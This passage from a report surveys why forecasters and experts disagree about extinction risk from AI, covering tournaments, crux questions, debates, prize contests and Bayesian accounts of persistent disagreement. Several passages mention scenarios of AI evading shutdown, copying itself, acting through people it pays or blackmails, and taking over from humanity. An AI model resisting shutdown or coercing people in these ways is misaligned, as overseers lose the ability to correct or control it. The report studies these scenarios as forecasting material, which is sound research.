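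The question about alignment researchers is expected to widen the gap most. In its median pair, a concerned participant called Riley starts at 30%, and would fall to 15% if the researchers halved their estimates but rise to about 34% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic at 0.0000001%, wouldn't move in either case. Both think the researchers are unlikely to halve their estimates, so Riley will most likely become more worried and the gap will widen. The VOD is −10% of the pair's original disagreement. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered this question said the outcome would make no difference to them. One explained that if these researchers couldn't convince him now, he saw little reason to follow them when they changed their minds.

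Participants may not react to these events as they predicted. The concerned group considered how their estimates would change if AI systems killed increasing numbers of people in two separate incidents. Their median estimate if this happened was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question, but 17% when they spent about an hour, so the event went from raising their estimate to slightly lowering it. Concerned participants also often expected particular policies to change their estimates very little, but several lowered their estimates during the project because of new policy attention. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

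Participants also considered each event separately. If AI evades shutdown, it probably also writes and deploys its own software, but nobody knows how participants would respond to both, so the effects of single cruxes can't simply be added together. The project shows that no single question on its list explains much of the disagreement, but several surprising answers in the same direction might still have a large effect.

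### Whether interviews produce better questions

The results may have been weak because the participants didn't find the best cruxes. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a more systematic way to look for them. Between May 2022 and October 2023, they interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. They asked each for plausible events that would significantly change their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100, and then for further events that would matter if the earlier ones had happened, which produced a branching tree. The interviews led to 75 forecasting questions.

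Eight forecasters with strong records, seven of them official superforecasters, then estimated how each answer would change their views. McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of the interview questions with the ten AI questions that attracted the most forecasters on two public platforms. Nine of the 13 scored as more informative than all ten platform questions. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (*p* = 0.025). Among those resolving later, they were on average eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

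The large ratio partly reflects how uninformative the popular questions were. The best of them had a mean VOI of 0.28% of the maximum. The best interview question, about AI causing large-scale deaths by 2050 with an ineffective response, reached 6.3%, which would still leave more than nine-tenths of a forecaster's uncertainty in place. The best interview question resolving by 2030 reached 3.6%. That question was whether AI systems in some country will do serious administrative harm, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for more than a year or preventing at least 5% of adults from voting in a national election.

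The comparison also favours the interviews because people choose questions on public platforms that they find interesting or important in themselves, and the platforms don't try to select the ones most informative about extinction. The result shows that a question's popularity is a poor guide to its informativeness, but it doesn't show that long interviews are the best way to find informative questions. McCaslin and colleagues recommend shorter interviews and fewer questions because the process took so much work. With only eight forecasters, one or two people's views could also have changed the ranking considerably.

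The experts and superforecasters differed in much the same way as the two groups in the adversarial collaboration. The superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harm, while the experts also valued questions about whether developers had managed to align advanced AI. But all the experts were highly concerned and all the superforecasters relatively sceptical, so the study can't separate the effect of expertise from that of already being worried.

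### Longer horizons and wider harms

The groups might instead agree about 2030 and disagree about what comes later. The sceptical group gave a 90% probability, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100. But the median date for AI replacing humans as the main force determining the future was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom answered "never".

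The sceptics explained the four centuries between these dates by arguing that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars. They also expected AI's physical skills to develop more slowly than its mental ones, and thought a powerful system might not be widely used because it cost too much or because people decided against it. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would be developed by 2100 but not widely deployed, compared with 4% in the concerned group. Concerned participants replied that an AI could act through computer systems, or through people it paid or blackmailed, long before good robots existed. They also expected human-level AI to speed up the research needed to improve it.

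The question's wording may explain some of the 405-year gap. Forecasters had to estimate when AI will have at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether this would include people who follow the advice of AI systems that really serve their interests, or who gradually turn themselves into artificial minds. Several participants said they wouldn't necessarily see such a change as bad.

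At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes: extinction caused by AI in any way, the loss of half the population, and average human well-being below 4 out of 10. The medians were as follows:

| At least one of these outcomes | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
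| None by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The last row shows the two groups nearly agreeing over a thousand years, with the concerned group giving a 40% probability of something going badly wrong and the sceptics 30%. Widening the outcome to include disasters that humanity would survive, while keeping the 2100 deadline, reduces the gap in log-odds from 5.34 to 1.88, although in percentage points it grows from about 20 to 27. Extending the deadline to 3023 then reduces the gap to 0.44 in log-odds and ten percentage points. Most of the narrowing in log-odds therefore comes from widening the outcome.

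The groups disagreed most about whether AI would deliberately cause human extinction by 2100 without any human intending it. The concerned group gave this a 12% chance and the sceptics 0.02%. But the sceptics gave a higher chance than the concerned group, 4% compared with 2%, to people misusing AI in a way that made life much worse. The reader who asked about AI advice in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary also reported similar views to the concerned group, but thought extinction about a fifth as likely as an extremely bad outcome from AI. For that reason, the reader thought the focus on extinction might be misleading.

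However, comparing only the medians overstates how much the two groups agree about the next thousand years. The sceptics' median of 70% for avoiding all of these outcomes is higher than the answers of at least three-quarters of the concerned group. The timing also differs, since almost all of the concerned group's probability falls before 2100 and most of the sceptics' falls after it. And nobody has a record of accuracy over a thousand years. Even so, differences in timing and in which harms count clearly explain more of the gap between the groups than any of the 2030 questions did.

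The discussions suggest that the goals of future AI systems were another source of long-term disagreement. Sceptics thought an AI could have a vast range of goals, very few of which would require killing everyone. Blake pointed out that people kill cockroaches in their homes but have never tried to kill them all. Concerned participants thought extinction could easily be a side effect of an AI using the Earth's resources for something else. One of them, Teshi, compared this to how humans have shaped most of the planet's surface, more than other mammals have. Another argued that a system with limited goals might be safe but would have trouble stopping someone else's system without such limits.

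### Different starting assumptions

Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that some of the disagreement has little to do with AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and rarely in the way a theory predicts, so they thought an argument with many steps was a poor guide to the future. The concerned group started from the idea that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that humanity would end after hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was that humans would survive alongside something smarter than themselves.

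Teshi traced the same difference to how people set up the calculation, much as Soares had in criticising Carlsmith's six premises. Sceptics list what has to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned people list what has to go right for it to survive. By the end of the project, people on both sides could describe this difference clearly, but they still preferred their own list.

The evidence that differing worldviews explain the disagreement comes mostly from the organisers' reading of what participants wrote and said. The organisers did not measure participants' general assumptions or check whether these predicted their estimates. "Worldview" can also be a convenient label for whatever other explanations fail to account for. The best numerical support is the finding about whose opinions people would follow. The concerned group's most informative 2030 question was uninformative to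 the median sceptic, which would be surprising if the two groups trusted the same people and lacked only the same facts.

The organisers also noticed that the sceptics spent longer on each question, met more of their deadlines and answered more emails. They suggest that sceptics may be more conscientious, and some early readers guessed that the concerned group might be more open to new experience. There is little evidence for either idea yet, and the difference may have other explanations. Many of the sceptics were practised forecasters who had already completed a project for the Forecasting Research Institute, and the concerned participants may have had less time. The institute has proposed studying personality directly. It also wants to find out whether people who distrust long theoretical arguments about AI also distrust them on other subjects, and whether that distrust goes with more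 accurate forecasts.

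## Debates, prize contests and joint statements

The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament and eight-week discussion took months of work from people who had agreed to forecast. Most people meet the arguments about AI catastrophe in a shorter form, such as a talk or an essay. A few organisers have recorded whether opinions changed afterwards, usually less carefully than the institute did.

### Audiences before and after an event

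In March 2026 Nate Soares, the most worried of Carlsmith's reviewers, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He made his case for about 13 minutes, and then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections he had gathered from colleagues and people in AI safety. One objection was that language models learn from human writing and may therefore understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares polled the audience anonymously before and after the event and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

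About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered both surveys. Each respondent chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if AI companies went ahead "largely unimpeded by external intervention". The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

The median makes the change look larger than it was. Fifty-four of the 89 people gave the same answer both times, 29 moved up and six moved down, and the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Because the answer ranges are so wide, the median jumps by 20 percentage points when it moves from one range to the next, and a few people changing their answers can be enough to cause that.

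How people responded depended on how much they had already heard about the arguments:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

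Before the event, people's estimates were not significantly related to how much they already knew about the arguments. After an hour of argument, those who had known less tended to give higher estimates (a correlation of −0.25). This fits the institute's two studies, where many participants had known the arguments for years and changed their estimates little.

The result for experts is weak because it rests on two people who moved down. Even if experts were as likely to move up as those who had heard "a great deal", there would be about an 8% chance that none of the ten would do so. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the objections. This is possible, but attendees classified themselves as experts. The survey also asked about familiarity only after the event, so people shaken by the talk could easily have decided that they had known very little before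 it, which would produce some of the same pattern.

Kestin and Soares had no control group, and their audience was self-selected. People may also have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just listened to, even in an anonymous poll. Both surveys assumed that companies would be largely unimpeded, so that assumption can't explain the rise. But it did largely rule out one reason for becoming less worried, the kind of political response that had reassured some concerned participants in the 2023 discussion.

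Before the event, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which left little room for agreement to grow. Afterwards, 96% agreed, and the share who agreed strongly had risen from 73% to 85%.

At a debate in Toronto in June 2023, Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark defended the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell opposed it. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) gives a swing of 3% against the motion, which made LeCun and Mitchell the winners, although most of the audience still supported it. In a news summary posted six days later, Munk Debates (2023) said that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, but a net swing can't show this, since it would also be 3% if 10% had switched to opposing the motion and 7% to supporting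 it.

A vote for or against also misses smaller changes, since someone whose risk estimate fell from 40% to 10% might well still call AI an existential threat. The Toronto debate had skilled advocates on both sides, while the Harvard event had one advocate and a questioner, so the arguments in Toronto may have cancelled each other out. But the audiences, questions and dates also differed, and two events are too few to test that explanation.

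### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

In September 2022 the Future Fund, which also started the superforecasters' reviews of Carlsmith's report, offered large prizes to anyone who could change its estimates. Nick Beckstead of the fund supplied the estimates and noted that his colleagues might not share them. He gave AGI a 20% chance of being developed by 2043 and a 60% chance by 2100. If AGI was developed by 2070, he gave a 15% chance that loss of control over it would cause human extinction or drastically curtail humanity's potential.

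An analysis that moved the 15% down to 7% or up to 35% would win $500,000, and one that moved it below 3% or above 75% would win $1.5 million. Beckstead recognised that contestants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit it was a mistake. The fund therefore planned to have superforecasters independently review some entries, and to pay a smaller prize if they thought the fund had wrongly passed over a winner.

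The thresholds were demanding. A fall from 15% to 7% is a change of 0.85 in log-odds, larger than the change in the AI experts' median in the persuasion tournament (0.72) or in the concerned group's median in the eight-week discussion (0.29). Beckstead had found some reviews of Carlsmith's report helpful but wrote that none would have won a large prize. The fund wanted big changes because they would be easier to recognise and have clearer consequences for its grants.

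The contest never produced a result. FTX went bankrupt in November, a month before the deadline, the fund's team resigned, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid. Good Judgment's superforecasters later gave 6% on nearly the same question. If the fund had adopted that estimate, the change would have been large enough for a $500,000 prize, but nobody knows whether it would have deferred to them that far.

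Open Philanthropy ran a smaller successor in 2023, with $225,000 for six essays on either the probability of AGI by 2043 or the probability of existential catastrophe from loss of control if AGI is developed by 2070. According to the contest rules (Open Philanthropy, 2023), the judges' initial estimates for the second question ranged from about 5% to about 50%, although all of them were employees and the organisation's published research on AI broadly represented their views.

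Two-thirds of an essay's score depended on whether it raised considerations that changed a judge's beliefs about when AGI would arrive or how dangerous it might be. The other third depended on how well it clarified the concepts involved. An essay could count as informative without changing anyone's central estimate, for instance by identifying a crux that showed what research to do next.

The contest drew 135 entries. In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft (2023) acknowledged that a different panel could reasonably have chosen other winners. The judges did not accept every argument in the winning essays, and sometimes liked a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected, so a prize did not show that an essay had persuaded the judges.

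When a reader asked how far Open Philanthropy had updated, Schukraft replied that he "wouldn't interpret these entries as collectively moving our views a ton". He added that the judges had been looking for the best challenges to their own worldview, so it was unsurprising that the winners were more sceptical about AI risk than the judges were. Another reader asked whether any entry had changed a judge's mind, and how, but the announcement contains no estimates from after the judging. The evidence that the contest moved its judges only a little is therefore one employee's impression, though it is still informative because an organiser would have had good reason to mention a large change.

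One of the two first-prize essays, by Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, used financial markets as evidence. People who expect AI to make them much richer, or to kill them, have less reason to save for the future. If investors widely expected either outcome within thirty years, long-term interest rates should be high. Rates were not high, so either the markets were wrong or such AI was further away.

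Readers disagreed about how useful this was. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz stood by a rebuttal he had already written. Daniel Eth thought it was obvious that markets didn't expect AGI, and couldn't see what the judges had learned. Ted Sanders, who had entered the contest himself, replied that investors have a lot of money at stake, so their opinion is at least some evidence. Matthew Barnett agreed that markets weren't expecting such AI but doubted that interest rates would necessarily rise if they were. The essay gave them a much more precise question to argue about, namely how far to trust markets on something unprecedented, but they did not settle it.

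Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for its report on the persuasion tournament, which Schukraft called "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". The challenge came mainly from what well-informed people still believed after months of discussion. Open Philanthropy found this more challenging than any of 135 essays, so it may have more to learn from careful records of other people's estimates than from another collection of arguments.

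### Opponents who expect the same next few years

Some of the best-known people in the debate have argued with each other directly. In late 2021 Yudkowsky published long written conversations with two other AI safety researchers, Richard Ngo and Paul Christiano. He and Ngo mainly discussed how hard alignment would be, and he and Christiano discussed how abruptly AI would transform the world. The conversations are useful as a history of the arguments, but they were not designed to measure whether anyone's estimate of the probability of catastrophe changed.

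Yudkowsky explained why he and Christiano found it hard to settle their dispute. He expected life to go on much as usual until the world suddenly began to end, while Christiano expected steady growth that might itself eventually end the world. Both would mostly extend existing trends to predict the next few years, so they could make very similar predictions and still disagree profoundly about what came later.

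Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. Kokotajlo and Lifland had also reviewed Carlsmith's report. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and predicts that its effects will spread gradually. At a two-day workshop in July 2025, members of both groups looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, then drafted a joint statement, and they all revised it until they were satisfied.

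*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, lists 11 points of agreement, several of them predictions. Both sides expected AI to match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, but neither would have been very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. They thought strong AGI, which can do virtually everything people can but faster and cheaper, would probably not arrive before 2029. They agreed that if it did arrive and come into use within a decade, its effects would be anything but normal.

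The two groups disagreed about how soon strong AGI would arrive. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thought it more likely than not within a decade, and gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 respectively. Kapoor and Narayanan did not expect it any time soon, and thought people would still outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. In a footnote, the two groups write that they "(wildly!) disagree" about the long-term future.

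The medians of Kokotajlo and his two *AI 2027* co-authors had moved since April, when his was 2028 and theirs were 2031. They attributed the change to events and to improvements in their forecasting model, and did not credit the discussions with Kapoor and Narayanan. The statement can't show whether anyone changed their mind, because it records only what all the writers could accept at the end.

Its wording also made agreement easier. For example, the writers said it was "possible" that AI would saturate the main benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, which someone could accept whether they thought it 15% or 85% likely. The *AI 2027* team also noted that they only barely agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029.

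The remaining points were mostly about policy. The writers wanted independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government, and no AI control over critical systems. They also agreed that alignment was unsolved and that developers should not rely on it as their only defence, but their reasons differed. Kapoor and Narayanan expected other ways of controlling AI to help manage the risks, while *AI 2027* predicted that those methods would fail once AI became far more capable than people. Both sides also opposed a secret attempt to have AI rapidly improve itself, though Kapoor and Narayanan expected limits outside the technology to hold back any such improvement. A government could adopt all of these policies without deciding who was right about the long term, at least until it had to choose how much to spend on alignment.

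Their earlier written exchanges had gone less well. In the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan complained that Scott Alexander, another *AI 2027* author, mostly talked past them in AI Futures Project's long response, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Alexander treated AI's ability to improve itself as central to the disagreement, while they thought it mattered little because better design could not remove the outside obstacles to building and using powerful systems. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* called the biggest disagreement between them "paradigmatic". Kapoor and Narayanan had found moderated conversations more useful than written rebuttals, partly because people could ask stupid questions in private before anything was published. If they are right, a written report is a poor way to resolve this kind of misunderstanding, because readers cannot ask its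 author what a word means.

The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, a much larger review chaired by Bengio, reports a range of expert views, so it does not need a shared estimate. People who think loss of control is implausible and people who think it is likely can both accept such a review as a fair account of their dispute, so their agreement on the text does not show that their estimates have moved closer. Researchers would have to question readers before and after they read the review to find out whether it changed anyone's mind.

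A small survey gives some idea of how much forecasts converge when forecasters accept the same fact. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten superforecasters, how likely it was that AI progress would roughly triple in speed before 2029. They measured progress by effective compute, which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. The median was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. When participants assumed that tests had shown AI outperforming human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. The gap fell from 12 percentage points to 2.5, and from 1.06 to 0.16 in log-odds, almost entirely because the superforecasters' median rose.

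Participants in this survey only predicted how they would respond to a hypothetical test result, and they didn't have to persuade anyone. METR also warned that some of the medians were fragile, because there were only 18 participants and their answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude.

The groups disagreed much more about what faster progress would do to the world. For four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of global energy consumption in a single year, the experts' median probabilities were all above 18% and the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration raised both groups' estimates by similar proportions, so the gap remained. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean the arrival of AGI, and expected it to change energy use massively. The superforecasters were divided on whether it meant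 AGI, and thought that even if it did, physical limits and human intervention would probably prevent such extreme effects.

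## Why people who share the arguments can still disagree

By the end of the 2023 discussion, the concerned and sceptical groups could summarise each other's best arguments, yet their median estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe were 20% and 0.12% respectively. At least one group may have been stubborn. Probability theory gives some support to this explanation, because honest people cannot knowingly go on disagreeing under certain conditions. But those conditions are demanding, and the forecasters probably did not meet them all.

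### When honest reasoners have to agree

The central result is a theorem that the mathematician Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). It concerns two people who start with the same probabilities for everything (the same priors) and then receive different information. If their current estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge, the estimates must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know both estimates, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. Two people who tell each other their estimates, and trust each other, have this kind of knowledge.

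An example adapted from Aumann's paper shows how two people can know each other's estimates and still disagree. A coin is equally likely to be under any of four cups, A, B, C and D. Cups A and D are red. Ann learns whether the coin is under one of the first two cups or one of the last two. Ben learns only whether it is under D. If it is under A, Ann puts the chance of a red cup at 1/2 and Ben puts it at 1/3. Each can work out the other's estimate, but Ben can't be sure that Ann knows his. He thinks the coin might be under C, in which case Ann couldn't tell whether his estimate was 1/3 or 1.

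The difference disappears when they tell each other their probabilities. When Ben says 1/3, Ann learns that the coin is not under D. If the coin were under C, she would now be certain that the cup was not red. She says her probability is still 1/2, so Ben rules out C and moves to 1/2 as well.

According to Wikipedia, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis later proved that conversations of this kind end in agreement when the number of possible situations is finite. Polemarchakis also showed that the two people can announce almost any estimates along the way, as long as they finish on the same number. In principle, two perfectly rational people could repeat 20% and 0.12% for ten rounds and agree in the eleventh. Months of stalemate therefore do not prove that someone is being unreasonable, though they give little reason to expect sudden agreement.

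The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, quoted in Econlib (2015), explain the theorem by describing another person's opinion as "a powerful summary of everything that person knows". But the summary doesn't show how much the person knows. In Aumann's example, two people each toss the same coin of unknown bias in private and estimate the chance that it lands heads next time. Someone who has seen one head in one toss should answer 2/3, and so should someone who has seen three heads in four tosses. A listener who hears only "2/3" can't tell which it was, and may give more weight to their own tosses until further exchanges settle the matter. A forecaster's 5% likewise doesn't show how much work went into it, which is one reason to ask for a written explanation too.

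The forecasters met some of Aumann's conditions more fully than others. In the persuasion tournament, strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's forecasts, so the estimates were not common knowledge. The estimates came closer to being common knowledge in the 2023 discussion, where the groups spent eight weeks examining each other's views.

Distrust of the other side's reasoning is a bigger problem. Aumann noted that people can respect each other's intelligence and still suspect each other of systematic bias. The psychologist Amos Tversky had suggested to him that people may disregard information that is unpleasant or doesn't fit what they already think. Someone who suspects an opponent of this will not treat the opponent's estimate as a fair summary of the evidence.

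The most doubtful assumption is that people share a common prior. The economist John Harsanyi had argued that differences in probability should come only from differences in information. Aumann admitted that his result might count against this view, since people who respect each other do disagree heartily, although hidden biases could also explain why. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* likewise calls the assumption problematic for real disputes. If Harsanyi was right about AI forecasters, exchanging information should eventually bring them together, but if they started with different priors, they may still disagree afterward.

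### What a shared argument does to two estimates

Bayes' rule gives the effect of evidence on people with different starting points. In log-odds it is a simple addition:

new log-odds = old log-odds + ln(likelihood ratio)

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if a catastrophe is coming, divided by the probability of seeing it if one isn't. If two readers accept evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, each reader's log-odds rise by ln 3, or about 1.10.

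| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned reader | 20% (log-odds −1.39) | 42.9% (−0.29) |
| Sceptical reader | 0.1% (−6.91) | 0.3% (−5.81) |
| Gap in percentage points | 19.9 | 42.6 |
| Gap in log-odds | 5.52 | 5.52 |

Both readers have responded correctly to the same evidence and agree about its strength, but anyone who looked only at percentage points would think it had driven them apart. Reassuring evidence of equal strength would take them to 7.7% and 0.03%, and would seem to have brought them together. Some of the narrowing in the tournament may have happened this way, because the medians of the superforecasters and the AI experts both fell.

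A ratio of 3 is fairly strong by the standards of this debate. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate how informative participants' best questions were with a sceptic whose estimate would rise from 1% to 3.37% if a certain event happened, which implies a ratio of about 3.5. Moving the sceptical reader in the table from 0.1% to 20% would require a ratio of about 250. If the concerned reader accepted the same evidence, their estimate would rise above 98%. Overwhelming evidence could make both readers nearly certain, but the gap between them in percentage points would first grow much wider.

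The gap in log-odds narrows only if the evidence affects the two readers differently, as it might if one of them already knew it. If the concerned reader took this evidence into account when arriving at 20%, they should not count it again, so only the sceptic moves and the gap falls from 5.52 to 4.42. Closing the gap would take about five independent arguments of this strength, all new to the sceptic and all familiar to the concerned reader. A report that collects published arguments is unlikely to contain that many if both readers have followed the debate for years, because arguments they have both already considered should move neither of them.

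The readers may also disagree about what the evidence means. In the 2023 discussion, a finding that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold (a likelihood ratio of about 10) but barely change the median concerned participant's (a ratio close to 1). A discussion could narrow the gap by changing how one side weighs such a finding, even if nobody learned a new fact.

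### Whether sceptics have heard less of the case

The most hopeful explanation would be that some experts know the arguments less well than others, since a good report could correct that. Field sent his survey mostly to people who had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and asked how well they knew several ideas from AI safety. Of those who answered, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind Carlsmith's worry about systems that seek power, and only 21% knew it well or fairly well. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem.

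People who knew these ideas were more worried. Those more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to agree less that "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" (a correlation of −0.23). Field also asked about scalable oversight, meaning methods of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Among those familiar with it, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. He suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the arguments than from rejecting them.

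The relationship is weak, however. A correlation of −0.23 means that familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The causation could also run the other way, with worry leading people to read more.

People's jobs may also explain much of the link between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that the risks are overstated. About one respondent in eleven was a safety researcher, and most of these came from the fellowship programme in which Field carried out the study. Safety researchers' average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.27 among academics. A rough calculation suggests that if all the safety researchers knew about instrumental convergence, they alone could produce a correlation of about −0.25, even if familiarity made no difference among everyone else.

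Field assigned passages to readers at random, which makes for a better test of cause and effect. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance, and very different passages had similar effects. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per passage, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Some readers understood a passage but disliked its reasoning. One complained that the writer had naively extrapolated from a graph and that trends can't predict the future.

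Lack of exposure affected both sides. The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with standard ideas in machine learning, so some of them may have been missing technical reasons for doubt. Exposure probably does matter for newcomers, since the people at the 2026 Harvard event who knew least about the arguments beforehand also changed their views most. But lack of exposure is a poor explanation for the views of the 2023 sceptics, who spent a median of 80 hours on the project and barely changed their minds.

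### Looking for confirmation when no feedback is coming

Karger and colleagues suspect that people in the tournament looked for evidence that confirmed their views because any embarrassing feedback was far off. If so, the bias should be stronger in forecasts for 2100 than for the following year. Strong proponents of AI risk did make particularly extreme long-range forecasts, but not extreme short-range ones. They also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

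Both results fit the explanation, but people who had weighed everything fairly could also produce this pattern of forecasts. Someone who expects AI to surpass people in the 2040s, and thinks disaster will probably follow, has no reason to make unusual predictions about 2024. Their forecasts would be ordinary for the near term and extreme for the long term. Yudkowsky's expectation of a sudden end is a view of this kind.

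Strong proponents' overestimation of other people's forecasts is harder to explain as a consequence of the theory. It suggests that they thought their case was more persuasive, or their view more common, than it was. But they may just have spent most of their time among people who agreed with them and assumed that people they didn't know held similar views.

The explanation also needs to be tested on sceptics. A sceptic who is wrong about extinction will never face embarrassing feedback, so the lack of a check on long-range forecasts should make sceptics careless too. The abstract of the 2025 article reports the pattern only for strong proponents. A matching test would check whether strong sceptics gave unusually low forecasts for 2100 but ordinary ones for the next few years, and whether they underestimated the experts' answers. It would also need a definition of "extreme" that treats both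 sides alike. In percentage points, an answer of 0.0001% is very close to the superforecasters' median of 0.38%, but in log-odds it is more than eight units away, much further than an answer of 50% is.

*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the tournament participants who were best at predicting other people's views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This seems to favour the sceptics, who may have understood their opponents better. But low estimates were common in the tournament, and this alone could have given the sceptics an advantage. If everyone assumes that others think much as they do, people whose own views are close to the typical answer will predict others' views well without any special insight.

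Feedback might not have produced agreement either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, scholars rarely abandoned their original theory. One wrote that the joint studies had shown when their own intuition held and when their collaborator's did. This improved their understanding of the subject without proving either side right. AI forecasters might similarly revise their reasons a good deal without changing their overall probability.

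The Forecasting Research Institute plans to use tournament questions that resolve in 2030 to see how short-range accuracy relates to accuracy over several years. A strong relationship would give participants a better reason to defer to whoever had done well, though forecasts for 2100 look much further ahead.

### Different starting points and distrust of long arguments

People can know the same facts and disagree about what follows from them. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) looked for the source of such disagreements in the Lex Fridman Podcast's long interviews, many of them with scientists and technologists. They had language models extract each guest's conclusions about AI and sort the premises into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. On existential risk, the models compared 9,182 pairs of arguments, each pairing one speaker's optimistic conclusion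 with another's pessimistic one. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs.

The models then searched for root disagreements, those that would remain if the speakers settled their other differences. The table compares each type's share of all premises with its share of the root disagreements.

| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
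| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements are about causal claims and forecasts, and only half as many are about facts as their share of the premises would suggest. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, agree about the current state of the technology, and neither thinks extinction is acceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether humanity could recover from a serious failure. Carlsmith and the superforecasters who reviewed his report also disagreed about whether humanity could recover.

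These percentages depend heavily on the judgement of the language models. About three-quarters of the conclusions in the collection rested on at least one premise that the speaker left unstated and the models had to supply. Speakers left values unstated more often than other kinds of premise, so the models may have missed some conflicts over them. Two people checked the extracted arguments for a sample of thirty speakers. The guests were also not answering each other, and a real exchange might have cleared up some differences and revealed new ones. Still, Koçak and colleagues point out that moral conflict was not the main source of disagreement in the 2023 discussion either, which had none of these problems.

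People tend to hold causal beliefs in groups, which makes it hard to argue about one at a time. Field found that people who expect future AI to be a tool without goals of its own also tend to think that we can switch it off and that the risks are overstated. Those who expect drives for self-preservation to emerge on their own tend to think AI researchers should worry about catastrophe. Koçak and colleagues found a similar division between guests who think AI is designed by its makers and those who think it emerges from training in ways its makers can't foresee. A person with either view will interpret a new argument in light of several related beliefs, and refuting one of them may leave the rest intact.

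People can reach very different probabilities from different starting points, even if they all calculate correctly. The sceptics of 2023 emphasised how long humanity has already survived. If that is about 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries, a standard rule of thumb for events that have never happened gives a 1 in 3,002 chance, or 0.03%, that humanity will die out in the next century. The concerned group started from what happened to species that met a more intelligent one. If half of those species died out (an invented figure), the starting point would be 50%. Someone who starts at 0.03% needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 750 to reach 20%. The two groups disagree about which past cases AI resembles, and history alone can't settle that.

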